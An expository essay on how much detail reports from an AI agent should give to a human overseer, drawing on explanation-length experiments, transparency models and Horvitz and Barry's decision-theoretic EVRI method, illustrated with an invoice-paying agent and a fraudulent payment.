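A new concept added more time than an extra line in all four columns. This is partly because defining a concept adds a line, but Narayanan and colleagues think that doesn't explain the whole effect. Some of the smaller estimates are uncertain. In the 2019 experiments, repetition had no statistically clear effect, and length had one in only one of the two settings (the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which). The time added per line also fell by about two-thirds between the two papers. Going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in 2018 but only 8 or 9 seconds in 2019, so a designer can't estimate the added time by multiplying a report's length by a fixed number of seconds.

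Accuracy changed much less than speed. Lage and colleagues found that none of these changes to the explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. In the 2018 medicine experiments, accuracy fell slightly as the list got longer but, unexpectedly, rose with the number of new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that a harder explanation may sometimes make people think more slowly and carefully.

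These results don't show that long reports are safe. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded many who struggled with the practice questions, so added difficulty was likely to slow participants down rather than cause errors. A finance manager with ten minutes before a meeting has to skim, and the experiments don't measure how many mistakes skimming causes. Narayanan and colleagues also cite a house-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which longer explanations made a model harder to predict accurately.

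The time a reader needs can depend more on what she has to do with an explanation than on how long it is. In the 2019 experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out the effect of a change than to predict a recommendation, about as much time as 14 to 18 extra lines would have added, and they made more mistakes. If the manager is likely to ask whether the agent would still have paid had the email come from someone else, the report should probably answer that for her, even if that adds a line or two.

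These experiments tested whether people could follow a system's rules. Spotting a mistake that the rules allow, such as the payment of invoice 31, is a separate task.

### Miller's number seven

Designers sometimes justify short explanations by citing "seven plus or minus two", from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. According to Lage and colleagues, the argument is that people can hold about seven items in working memory, so explanations should stay within a similar limit.

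Working memory limits what people can keep in mind at once, but a report stays on the screen. If the manager can judge each entry separately, she can forget the harmless ones as she goes, so even a long list can be easy to read. She needs working memory mostly for facts she has to combine. In the invoice trace, she has to remember an email while she reads the next five entries, then connect it with the changed bank details. The trace would be hard to use even if it had only seven entries, with those two facts at opposite ends.

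The size of an "item" also depends on the reader. Lage and colleagues give the example of CIAFBINSA, which is nine items to some people but three to anyone who recognises CIA, FBI and NSA. Psychologists call each of these groups a chunk. An experienced manager may take in "new bank details by email, not confirmed by phone" as one familiar warning, while a new colleague has to work out how the facts are related.

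In the alien experiments, Lage and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy as lists grew from two to five to ten lines, so there is no sign of a cut-off at seven. But three lengths are too few to rule out a limit at another length or for harder material.

In both sets of experiments, people were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the researchers wrote out a recurring combination of facts each time instead of giving it a name, though a reader of Miller might expect names to help. Lage and colleagues think the definitions may have made the list harder to scan. Familiarity may also matter. "FBI" helps because readers already know it, but they have to learn the alien meaning of "windy" and then look it up again. A manager would probably read "bank details changed after an unconfirmed email" faster than "Type B record event", even with Type B defined at the top of the page.

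### Complete explanations and oversimplified ones

The shortest report would be best if extra material always slowed people down without helping them. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) found that a compromise between detail and simplicity did not work best, contrary to their expectation.

The researchers built a system that recommended songs to 17 people with no background in computer science. It chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs based on features such as loudness and tempo. Participants listened to up to eight songs and read explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had recommended it.

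The researchers varied soundness by changing how they explained the choice of song. The most sound version described the 100 trees the system used and showed a few as examples. A less sound version described a single tree trained to imitate them, and the least sound described a tree that used only one feature, as if the system had picked a song purely for its loudness. To vary completeness, they showed 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners and included or left out the system's confidence and an overview of the process.

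| Version | Participants | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Very sound and very complete | 4 | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and mostly high trust |
| Medium on both | 5 | Most scores were among the lowest |
| Very sound but incomplete | 4 | Scores among the worst, and many unanswered questions |
| Complete but oversimplified | 4 | Second-best average score, but the three lowest trust ratings |

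The score counted a participant's correct statements about the system minus the incorrect ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. Nobody scored above 8.4. People who got very complete explanations mentioned more features that the system used (an average of 5.5, compared with 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it didn't use (4.6, compared with 6.3).

Soundness alone didn't help in the same way. The descriptions of the 100 trees took up so much of people's attention that they looked at the overview of the process about half as often as those with the oversimplified version. They also mentioned about twice as many doubts and gaps in their knowledge as everyone else. A similar report on payment 27 might describe in detail how the agent matched the invoice to an account code, and leave the manager no time to learn that the agent accepts new bank details from any email.

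Oversimplifying caused a different problem. Participants could tell that something was wrong, and one complained that the explanation kept returning to loudness and never mentioned energy or anything else. They found these explanations mentally demanding and trusted them least, but still thought they were worth the effort of reading. Kulesza and colleagues warn that people may come to disregard explanations they don't believe. If an audience won't read a full and accurate account, the researchers would sacrifice some soundness before completeness.

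That advice suits a music recommender better than an agent with access to a bank account. A listener who wrongly believes that the system chose a song for its loudness loses nothing. A manager who reads that the agent changed the bank details "because the supplier requested it" might let £18,400 go to a fraudster. The study was also designed as a qualitative investigation, with only four or five people in each group. It is decent evidence that medium completeness and medium soundness aren't automatically a good compromise, but weak evidence that completeness generally matters more than soundness.

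Complete explanations did not prevent every mistake either. All the participants received a full list of the information the system used, yet every one of them assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One had read the list several times before asking whether the system used lyrics. Xuan and colleagues, whose participants read too much into correct explanations, suggested stating an explanation's limits. The list given to Kulesza's participants came close to doing that, but they still made these mistakes.

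### Everything at once or in stages

Progressive disclosure seems to solve this problem by hiding details at first but keeping them available. Nielsen's *Progressive Disclosure* defines it as showing only the most important options initially and revealing specialised ones when the user asks. He cites four decades of evidence that novices learn faster and make fewer errors this way, while experts need only an extra click. He expects the technique to matter even more for AI answers and long-running agents. Springer and Whittaker's *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) applied the idea to explanations of how algorithms make decisions.

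The evidence Nielsen has in mind is about software features, though. Someone can print a letter without ever opening the advanced print settings, but an overseer who never opens a report's details may miss the reason to stop a payment.

*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) tested whether overload comes from the amount of information or from its arriving all at once. Anik and Bunt wrote summary and detailed explanations of the data used to train AI systems, with the same core content in both. Each explanation had one form that showed everything immediately and another that revealed information on demand. The 32 participants used the explanations to assess AI systems, then answered questions about their trust, understanding and mental effort.

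The detailed versions increased cognitive load, but participants preferred them and felt they understood the systems better. Revealing the information in stages did not effectively reduce the load. It made participants feel they had learned more, but had no meaningful effect on their trust or on how well they thought they understood the system. In this experiment, the amount of information seems to have mattered more than whether participants saw it all at once.

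Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, gives a different account of the same study. According to the page, participants preferred the summaries, and delivering the detailed version in stages reduced its load to about that of the summaries. The published abstract and *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), a workshop paper by Anik and Bunt, agree with each other, so they are the better guide to the results.

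Staging may still reduce load in some cases, even though it did not in this study. With 32 people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Load was also only moderate with the detailed explanations, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so there was little overload to relieve. And someone asked to assess a system has a reason to open every section, in which case they end up reading as much as if everything had been shown from the start.

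Progressive disclosure reduces reading only if people leave some details unopened, and whether that is safe depends on what the first screen shows. If the invoice agent's first screen shows "40 invoices paid", with the details one click away, the manager has no reason to open invoice 27. If it shows that one supplier's bank details changed without a phone call, she can open that case and leave the other 39 closed. Progressive disclosure doesn't help the agent choose the right case to show first, and it makes a wrong choice harder to notice.

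Kulesza and colleagues propose a less usual order, in which an explanation starts with the concrete case and lets people "drill up" to the general account. Their listeners mostly used the explanation of the particular song and seldom looked at the general overview. But half of those who used the overview described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other explanation. An invoice report could start with payment 27 and link to a page on how the agent handles changes to suppliers' records.

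### Levels of transparency and workload

Research on automation in aviation, defence and similar fields usually varies the kind of information that operators receive as well as the amount. Much of it uses the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. The model has three levels, which roughly match Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. For payment 27 they might look like this:

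- Level 1, the agent's goals and intentions: "Changing supplier 27's bank details, then paying £18,400 at five o'clock."
- Level 2, its reasons: "An email gave the new account. Nobody has confirmed it by phone."
- Level 3, the outcomes it expects: "The money will reach the new account today and may be impossible to recover."

Designers normally add these levels cumulatively, so a level 3 display also includes levels 1 and 2. However, a report's level doesn't determine its length. All three levels for payment 27 take a few seconds to read, while a report with only level 1 information about the whole run could fill 321 entries.

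A higher level can make the overseer's work easier or harder. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* gives the example of a robot that tells people the cause of abnormal conditions on a road, so they don't have to guess. But a long account of a decision, or a complicated animation, takes effort to process. Giving the manager the reasons for payment 27 saves her a search through the inbox, but for an honest invoice it may only give her one more sentence to read.

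This may be part of why experiments disagree. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments related to safety-critical work. Reviews and meta-analyses in this field suggest that greater transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing their decisions or increasing their perceived workload, although not every meta-analysis finds a reliable average gain in performance. A technical report by DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, describes contradictory results from individual experiments. Mercado and colleagues found that people thought a system more usable when it gave its reasoning and uncertainty, while Stowers and colleagues found that adding uncertainty made it seem less usable. The most transparent version did not always produce the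 best outcome.

The reassuring results about workload also depend partly on people noticing their own effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants tried to understand code with or without help from generative AI. One measure of workload was how quickly they reacted to a separate signal while they worked, since slower reactions suggest that the main task leaves less attention to spare. Reactions were 11.2% slower with AI help, but participants did not report a higher workload. Their scores on a comprehension quiz were nearly the same, at 3.22 out of 4 with help and 3.23 without it.

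The AI in that study was an assistant whose output was not a report on its own decisions, so the 11.2% figure does not transfer to overseers. But the study does show that people can work harder without realising it. Operators who say on a questionnaire that a more transparent display took no extra effort may be right, or they may have less attention left for their other screens than they think.

Minimizing the overseer's workload would not be a good aim either. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes the relationship between workload and performance as an inverted U. People make more errors when a task overwhelms them, and also when it demands so little that they get bored and stop paying attention. A manager who sees "40 invoices paid" every afternoon for six months has almost no workload, but she may have stopped reading the report by the time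 something is wrong.

### What people prefer and what helps them judge

Participants in the alien experiments liked longer explanations less, but Anik and Bunt's participants preferred the detailed versions. One difference is that the alien questions forced people to work through the rules to get an answer, so extra lines were a nuisance. Lage and colleagues add that people on Mechanical Turk effectively earn more per hour when they finish faster, which may have affected their ratings.

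Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, studied preferences more directly. They used a system that infers events such as illegal fishing from ship movements and written reports, and had it explain its conclusions at several levels of detail. In the main study, 111 people compared pairs of explanations and rated how well they understood each one, how satisfying, complete and trustworthy it was, and whether it had enough detail. They generally rated the more detailed one higher.

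Restating known facts and spelling out each logical step did not significantly improve the ratings, though, and many participants called the result repetitive. For example, pointing out that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25 did not improve an explanation of a heatwave prediction. Definitions and rules that connected the facts were more popular. In a smaller study, one of five defence experts was glad to learn that "illegal fishing activities", as technically defined, need not involve fish. For the invoice report, this suggests cutting entries such as "opened supplier record" before cutting the rule for when the agent may change bank details.

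Blom and colleagues note that they measured which explanations people liked, not whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision. Preferences matter because nobody benefits from a report they refuse to read, but they are poor evidence that a report works. Anik and Bunt likewise warn that, although their detailed explanations scored well on trust and perceived understanding, participants may only have felt that they understood. The researchers tried to check this by judging the accuracy of participants' criticisms of the systems, but concede that the test is limited, partly because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. Participants also overlooked parts of the detailed explanations, which could leave them confident but with an incomplete picture.

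In medicine, a more reassuring report can be worse for the person using it. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues of systems that advise clinicians, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to overreliance. Brief explanations, or none, prevented overreliance but reduced trust. Choosing the version that clinicians said they trusted most would therefore have meant choosing the one that made them more likely to accept bad advice.

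All these comparisons assume that people read what they get. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) put an attention test inside the explanations, and participants failed it because the great majority had not read every explanation in detail. The researchers expected hasty participants to do worse, but first choices made in under two seconds were right 65.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those that took over 20 seconds. Many participants could apparently solve the tasks by glancing at the data and the AI's suggestion, so skipping the explanation was a reasonable way to save effort.

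The researchers wonder whether people read closely only when they hope to learn something, for instance because the AI disagrees with their first choice. The finance manager would seldom have that reason to read closely. She has no opinion about payment 27 before the agent schedules it, and the previous 26 invoices gave her no reason to form one.

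## Calculating which information is worth showing

If the finance manager will read only a line or two carefully, someone has to choose which lines to show. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, proposed a way to calculate this. A fact should be shown if the reader can expect to make a better decision with it than without it, after allowing for the time it takes to read.

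They developed the method for engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, an engineer had to decide whether to continue the burn, stop it or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle. Stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or miss a chance to return to Earth. An expert estimated how the risk of engine damage grows if a burn continues during a propellant failure, and the graph of these estimates covers only five seconds. The engineer also had to track tank pressures, temperatures, voltages and currents on a cluttered screen.

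### Why free information can hurt

In decision theory, free information never makes an ideal decision maker worse off on average. Suppose she is about to learn $s$, and let $\mathrm{EU}(A \mid s)$ be the expected value of action $A$ once she knows it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_A \mathrm{EU}(A \mid s)\right] \;\geq\; \max_A \mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{EU}(A \mid s)\right]$$

On the left she chooses her action after learning $s$, and on the right she chooses before. Waiting can't hurt her, because she can still take the action she would have chosen without $s$. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the same reason, but cautions that real people may misread a signal or give it the wrong weight.

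*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation computed from a model's input and prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. An ideal manager with all 321 entries wouldn't need the one-line warning about supplier 27, because she would already have drawn the same conclusion from them. The warning helps a real manager because she won't get through the entries in time.

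A real manager also can't ignore an entry until she has read enough of it to know it is irrelevant. Horvitz and Barry say that extra information takes time to review and can confuse people who must take in a lot of data quickly. They cite Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a study in which people in distracting surroundings could reason about no more than two concepts at once. But their argument only requires that reading takes time and that the situation gets worse in the meantime, so it doesn't depend on a fixed limit.

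### The expected value of revealed information

Suppose that paying a genuine invoice is worth 10 to the company, paying a fraudulent one costs 100, and holding an invoice is worth 0. If the probability of fraud is $p$, paying is worth

$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

so the manager should pay if $p$ is below 10/110, or about 9%, and hold the invoice if it is above.

| Probability of fraud | Value of paying | Value of holding | Best action |
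|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 0 | Pay |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0 | Pay |
| 9.1% | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 30% | −23 | 0 | Hold |

The core display shows the supplier, the amount and the purchase order, which together imply a 2% chance of fraud, so the manager pays the invoice. (This rate is unrealistically high, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier.) However, the computer also has a record that the supplier's bank account changed, which raises the chance of fraud to 30%. If the manager knew this, she would hold the invoice.

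Given all the information the computer has, the payment was worth −23, whether or not she knew it. Revealing the changed bank account therefore gains the company $0 - (-23) = 23$, even though the value she expects falls from 7.8 to 0. She expected 7.8 only because she didn't know the account had changed.

Horvitz and Barry call this gain the expected value of revealed information, or EVRI. Let $H_j$ be the possible states of the world (here, genuine or fraudulent) and $u(A, H_j)$ the value of taking action $A$ in state $H_j$. Write $E$ for all the evidence the computer has, $D$ for the part already on display, and $e$ for a fact that the display could add. The probabilities come from a "gold-standard" model, which represents the best available expertise. The calculation has three steps:

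1. Find the best action for someone who knows only what is on display:

$$A^*(D) = \arg\max_A \sum_j u(A, H_j)\, p(H_j \mid D)$$

2. Work out what that action is really worth, using all the evidence:

$$\mathrm{eu}[A^*(D)] = \sum_j u(A^*(D), H_j)\, p(H_j \mid E)$$

3. Repeat both steps with $e$ added to the display, and subtract:

$$\mathrm{EVRI}(e) = \mathrm{eu}[A^*(D+e)] - \mathrm{eu}[A^*(D)]$$

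The EVRI quantifies the decisional sense of sufficiency, so it is zero when the fact does not change the best action. If the changed account raised the chance of fraud only to 5%, and the computer had no further evidence, payment would still be best and revealing the change would gain nothing.

#### Adding the cost of reading

The net expected value of revealed information, or NEVRI, also subtracts the loss caused by the delay. If the delay from reading about the changed account is equivalent to a loss of 2, revealing it is worth $23 - 2 = 21$ when the chance of fraud is 30%, and $0 - 2 = -2$ when the chance given all the evidence is only 5%.

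A fact can therefore change the right action and still not be worth reading. At a 10% chance of fraud, for example, the manager should hold the invoice, but the benefit over paying it is only 1, less than the reading cost of 2. The line about the bank account becomes worth showing when the chance of fraud reaches about 10.9%, slightly above the 9.1% at which the best action changes.

Subtracting a fixed cost is a simplification. Horvitz and Barry instead make the value of each outcome depend on how long the person takes to act. If $t(D)$ is the time needed to read display $D$, they replace $u(A, H_j)$ with $u(A, H_j, t(D))$ in the first two steps and then subtract as before. This matters when there is a deadline. If the manager opens the full trace at 4:30, she will finish reading at about 5:23, after the money has gone and it is too late to hold the payment. The trace therefore gains her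 nothing, although it contains the same fact as the one-line warning.

#### Facts that mislead

Free information can't hurt an ideal decision maker on average, but a single fact can still lead her to the wrong action. Suppose the changed account alone would raise the chance of fraud to 30%, but the computer also has a note that a colleague phoned the supplier and confirmed the change. With both facts, the chance of fraud is 5%. If the display shows only the changed account, she holds an invoice she should have paid and loses 4.5, plus 2 for her reading time. If it shows both, she pays the invoice, as she would have with neither fact, and loses only the reading time.

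This is consistent with the general result. Knowing that an account has changed helps her overall, because nobody has phoned most of those suppliers, and makes her do worse only when somebody has. The computer can identify those cases before it displays anything, which gives it an advantage over a person who has to decide what to look up.

Horvitz and Barry therefore distinguish EVRI from the ordinary expected value of information, which applies when nobody knows yet what a test or sensor will reveal. Suppose bank accounts change on 5% of invoices. If the display always says whether the account has changed, the information improves the manager's decisions by $0.05 \times 23 = 1.15$ per invoice on average, but costs 2 to read each time. Over 40 invoices, she loses 34. If the display mentions the account only when it has changed, she gets the same benefit from reading about two lines a day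 instead of 40, and she gains 42. She must know the rule, though, to understand that no line means the account hasn't changed.

#### Facts that matter only together

Choosing the best display means comparing combinations of facts, and there are far too many combinations to check them all. The 321 entries in the invoice trace have $2^{321}$ possible subsets, a number with 97 digits. Horvitz and Barry suggest instead considering one item at a time, looking only a few steps ahead, or choosing among a few ready-made groups of related data.

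Considering one item at a time can fail badly when facts matter only in combination. Suppose a changed account and an email from an unfamiliar address each imply an 8% chance of fraud alone, but 30% together. Neither fact alone would change the manager's action, so a program that tests them separately would leave out both, and the payment would go through. Showing the pair would be worth $23 - 4 = 19$.

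The opposite problem can arise when the display already shows everything and the program only chooses what to highlight. In Horvitz and Barry's simple version, the program calculates how much worse the decision would be if each item were hidden in turn. If the email and the supplier's record both show the new account, hiding either one makes no difference because the other is still visible. Both get a value of zero, so the program highlights neither. Grouping related entries avoids this, provided the designer knows which entries are related.

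### Allowing for what the user will actually do

EVRI assumes that the person at the screen will take the best action for the information she has. Horvitz and Barry think this is reasonable for experts but not for novices. Their expected value of displayed information, or EVDI, replaces the best action with a prediction of what the user will do. If $p(A_i \mid D)$ is the probability that she takes action $A_i$ after seeing display $D$, then

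$$\mathrm{EVDI}(e) = \sum_i p(A_i \mid D+e) \sum_j u(A_i, H_j, t(D+e))\, p(H_j \mid E) \;-\; \sum_i p(A_i \mid D) \sum_j u(A_i, H_j, t(D))\, p(H_j \mid E)$$

The inner sums give the value of each action according to all the evidence, and the outer sums average over the actions she might take.

Suppose a new colleague always pays when she sees only the core display. When she also sees that the account has changed, she holds the invoice 60% of the time, because she doesn't always realise what the change could mean. Displaying the fact is worth $0.6 \times 23 = 13.8$, or 11.8 after the reading cost. A second sentence, "Fraudsters often ask for payments to a new account," costs 1 to read and raises the share of invoices she holds to 90%. The two sentences together are worth $0.9 \times 23 - 3 = 17.7$, so the second adds 5.9. The experienced manager would have held the invoice anyway, so for her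 the second sentence is worth −1.

EVDI also shows how information can do harm even if it takes no time to read. An invoice might have a 2% chance of fraud on all the evidence but come from an email address the colleague hasn't seen before. If displaying the address makes her nervous enough to hold half of such invoices, she loses an average of $0.5 \times 7.8 = 3.9$ per invoice. An ideal reader would give the address the right weight and pay the invoice.

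To use EVDI, a designer has to predict people's reactions. Horvitz and Barry first considered asking expert trainers what trainees would do in each situation, but this required assessing many situations. Trainers found it easier to start with the expert model of the engines and remove the distinctions and connections that a trainee wouldn't know about. The resulting model predicts what a trainee will believe after seeing certain readings. The designer then predicts actions from those beliefs, assuming either that people choose what seems best to them or, more cautiously, that they are more likely to choose an action the better it seems.

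Alternatively, a company can measure people's reactions. Guo and colleagues recommend three estimates. The first is the most that an ideal decision maker could gain from the available information. The second is how much of that gain people's existing decisions fail to capture. The third is the effect of giving people the explanation. In their example of doctors deciding whether to order a biopsy, the ideal gain was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of what the ideal decision maker would have scored without any information on the individual patient. If the ideal gain had been close to zero, no explanation could have helped much, so there would have been little reason to test one.

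### What Vista did

The Vista project, which began in 1991, put some of these ideas into practice. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, 1993) describes an early prototype called VPROP. VPROP used a Bayesian network, a model of how possible causes affect the probability of each observation, to estimate which faults could explain the Shuttle's sensor readings. For example, the network included both a leaking tank and a broken sensor as possible causes of a low pressure reading.

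VPROP could show a brief summary of an engine while it appeared normal. When the probability that the engine was normal fell below a threshold, its panel expanded and its button turned red. VPROP then listed the possible faults twice, once by likelihood and once by urgency. It calculated urgency by multiplying each fault's likelihood by the harm that delay would cause, so an unlikely fault could top the urgency list if it would cause serious damage within seconds. Engineers could also open any data by hand.

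The next version, Vista-II, went into service at Mission Control in 1993. According to *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, it ranked four actions by expected value: continue the burn, stop it, or switch to one of two backup configurations. The starting probabilities and values came from surveys of all the flight controllers responsible for these burns. Controllers could set the fault probability at which a detailed display replaced the summary. They could also have the program freeze its diagnosis above a certain probability, because some faults look convincing at first but then resemble something else as the readings develop.

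Vista-II used decision theory to rank actions, but its displays switched when a fault became probable enough, not when a calculation found that the extra detail would improve the engineer's decision. Horvitz and Barry were still working on displays controlled by EVRI in 1995:

| Feature | Status in 1995 |
|---|---|
| Ranking faults by probability and actions by expected value | In service in Vista-II |
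| Switching from summary to detail when a fault is likely | In service in Vista-II |
| Using EVRI to highlight critical readings in colour | In a prototype of Vista-III |
| Using EVRI to add supplementary data or expand panels | Under exploration |
| Using EVDI to adapt displays to less experienced users | User models built and tested; considered promising for training |

They expected NASA to certify Vista-III for use within a year. They also report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but give no measurements of whether engineers made faster or better decisions. Vista is therefore good evidence that a working control room could use a display based on probabilities and values, but it doesn't show how much the display helped.

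### The information bottleneck

EVRI helps a designer choose among facts that someone has already described. The designer also has to decide how finely to describe them. A report on changes to suppliers' records could list every old and new value, sort the changes into five types, or simply separate the changes that need a phone call from those that don't. The information bottleneck is a mathematical method for making this choice. It looks for the description $Z$ that maximises

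$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $X$ is the full detail, such as the exact change to a supplier's record.
- $Y$ is what the reader needs to predict, such as whether somebody should phone the supplier.
- $Z$ is the shorter description that she sees.
- $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely.
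- $I(Y;Z)$ is the informativeness of the description, the number of bits it reveals about what she needs to predict.
- $I(X;Z)$ is its complexity, the number of bits it retains about the full detail.
- $\beta$ is the price of complexity. A higher $\beta$ favours simpler descriptions.

Suppose there are eight equally common kinds of change, and two of them require a phone call. A description that names the exact kind has a complexity of 3 bits, while a label that says only "phone" or "no need to phone" has a complexity of 0.81 bits. Both provide all 0.81 bits of information about whether to phone. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the label is better, because it scores $0.81 - 0.1 \times 0.81 \approx 0.73$ and the detailed description scores $0.81 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.51$. If $\beta$ is greater than 1, even the label scores below zero, and the best description is an empty one.

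The bottleneck measures information in bits, without accounting for the consequences of not having it. Knowing for certain whether an invoice is fraudulent, when the chance is 2%, provides only 0.14 bits on average. Knowing which of two equally common account codes the agent chose provides a full bit, about seven times as much, although a wrong code is easy to correct and a fraudulent payment may not be. The method can still produce good categories for fraud if the designer makes fraud the quantity $Y$, but she has to decide for herself that fraud matters more than account codes. Sanneman and colleagues similarly note that informativeness doesn't explicitly represent some prediction errors as worse than others. They therefore measured distortion instead, which is the average squared error when someone predicts $Y$ as well as possible from $Z$.

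#### Testing the link to workload and understanding

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match what people experience. They expected more complex descriptions to increase workload and more distorted ones to reduce understanding. Participants had to learn a reward function, which describes an agent's goals by specifying how many points it earns in each situation.

In one experiment, each square of a five-by-five grid had a value between −1 and 1. In the "Manhattan" grid, values fell steadily with distance from the best square, while in the other grid they were random. Participants saw a simplified heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions. A second experiment used colours whose value changed with the amount of blue they contained, either smoothly or in sudden jumps.

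More detailed maps usually have less distortion, so the researchers needed a way to vary detail and distortion separately. They made some maps for the wrong purpose, for example by grouping squares by their horizontal position instead of their value. Such a map can be as complex as a good one but reveals much less about where the points are.

After each map, participants ranked features by importance, and the researchers compared the ranking with the correct one. Participants also chose the best route they could through a grid, and the researchers scored that route relative to the best and worst possible ones. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental effort and related demands. They analysed data from 45 people in each experiment.

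The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A value near zero means the two quantities hardly rise or fall together.

| Relationship | Random grid | Manhattan grid | Colours, smooth | Colours, jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and correct ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Distortion and quality of route | −0.68 | −0.63 | Weak, not significant | Weak, not significant |
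| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23, not significant | 0.24, not significant | 0.18, not significant |

Distortion tracked understanding well when participants ranked features. This is perhaps not very surprising, because a map that puts all the squares in one region contains no information about their order. The result mainly confirms that people could read the maps and use the information in them.

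The link with routes appeared in the grid experiment but not in the colour experiment. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that some people guessed the best route by luck, even with an uninformative map. The display may also have contributed, because the heat map in the grid experiment covered the same squares that participants had to cross, while in the colour experiment they had to look up each colour's value on one chart and then apply it to a separate grid. A description can therefore have low distortion and still be hard to act on. The invoice manager would have a similar problem if her report identified suspicious payments by supplier number but the payment screen listed them by name.

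The link between complexity and workload was weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of the four settings taken separately. It became significant in both experiments when the researchers combined each experiment's two settings and allowed for some people generally reporting more effort than others. Each bit of complexity added an estimated 33.5 points on their workload scale for the grids and 39.4 for the colours. However, the colour task started about 76 points higher than the grid task at zero complexity, roughly the effect of two extra bits, so the amount of detail in an explanation was evidently only part of what made the work hard.

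The researchers propose choosing the highest acceptable workload, finding the complexity it permits, and then minimising distortion at that level. They acknowledge that the relationship between workload and complexity may not be linear, and that oversimplifying could make an explanation harder to interpret. The second concern is realistic, since listeners in Kulesza and colleagues' study found oversimplified explanations mentally demanding. The researchers' maps also relied on knowing the true reward function, which is often unavailable in practice, and the exact method may become too slow for larger problems.

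### Objections

One objection to EVRI is that it makes the overseer redundant. The computer has to work out the best action before it can calculate what a fact is worth to her. If it has already worked out that the company should hold payment 27, it could hold the payment itself.

One reply is that the overseer may have information the computer lacks. Suppose the chance of fraud is 30% on the computer's evidence, but the manager spoke to the supplier on Monday and can tell whether the change of account is genuine. An automatic hold is worth 0. If she sees the changed account, she can release the 70% of such payments that are genuine and stop the rest, which is worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ on average. The display has to show her the change, because the instruction "hold" alone wouldn't remind her of Monday's conversation. Horvitz and Barry recognised that experts sometimes have deeper insight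 than the computer, and wanted future systems to detect when this was likely.

Overseers don't always add what they could, though. In an experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value an ideal decision maker could have obtained from the available information. People captured about 15% on their own and about 30% after seeing the AI's predictions. People and the AI relied on different clues, so a combination could in principle have beaten both, but showing people the predictions did little to make them use the clues they had missed. If this were typical, the objection would be right about many routine decisions, and the case for an overseer would depend on unusual ones where she knows something important.

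Another reply is that the computer may be wrong about the best action, but such errors are a problem for EVRI too. If the fraudster's email leads the model to estimate a 5% chance of fraud instead of 30%, the model will calculate that the line about the bank account has a value of −2, when it is really worth 21. The model will then leave the line out, and the overseer won't see the fact she needs to correct it.

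Shuttle engineers were better protected from this. Barry and colleagues explain that the possible faults and valid responses were known in advance, and the engine did not control which readings appeared on the screen. An invoice agent can make mistakes that nobody has listed, and if it writes its own report, one misunderstanding can affect both the payment and the choice of what to show. The company could reduce this risk by having separate software check the supplier database for changed accounts, however the agent interpreted the email. That software would still miss kinds of fraud its designers hadn't thought of.

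Designers also object to EVDI on practical grounds, because user models take a lot of work to build. Horvitz and Barry shared this concern and found EVRI more suitable for live monitoring of the Shuttle, where only experts made the decisions. They hoped that software would eventually learn from data how users behave. Jameson, Großmann-Hutter and colleagues took this approach to interfaces in general, using earlier empirical results to predict the consequences of a system's possible actions. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) offers an easier way to find useful facts. It compares people's recorded decisions with those of an ideal decision maker to see which information people aren't using, and suggests that explanations focus on information the AI already uses but people don't.

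Both methods depend on having enough relevant records. A company will soon learn how its manager responds to ordinary invoices, but it may have only a few real frauds to learn from. Her habits can also change once the display changes. If the new report is usually right, she may start approving any invoice that carries no warning, and the old records will no longer predict what she does.

EVRI also leaves out the value of information that changes no present action but would help the manager later. A line about an honest change of bank account has a value of −2 today. If reading it gave her even a 3% chance of recognising a fraud next month that she would otherwise have paid, at a loss of 100, that future benefit would be worth 3, which outweighs the −2. Decision theory allows a designer to include future decisions in the calculation, but predicting what someone will learn from one line is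 much harder than predicting whether she will hold one invoice. Horvitz and Barry suggest using EVDI to teach trainees which information is most important.

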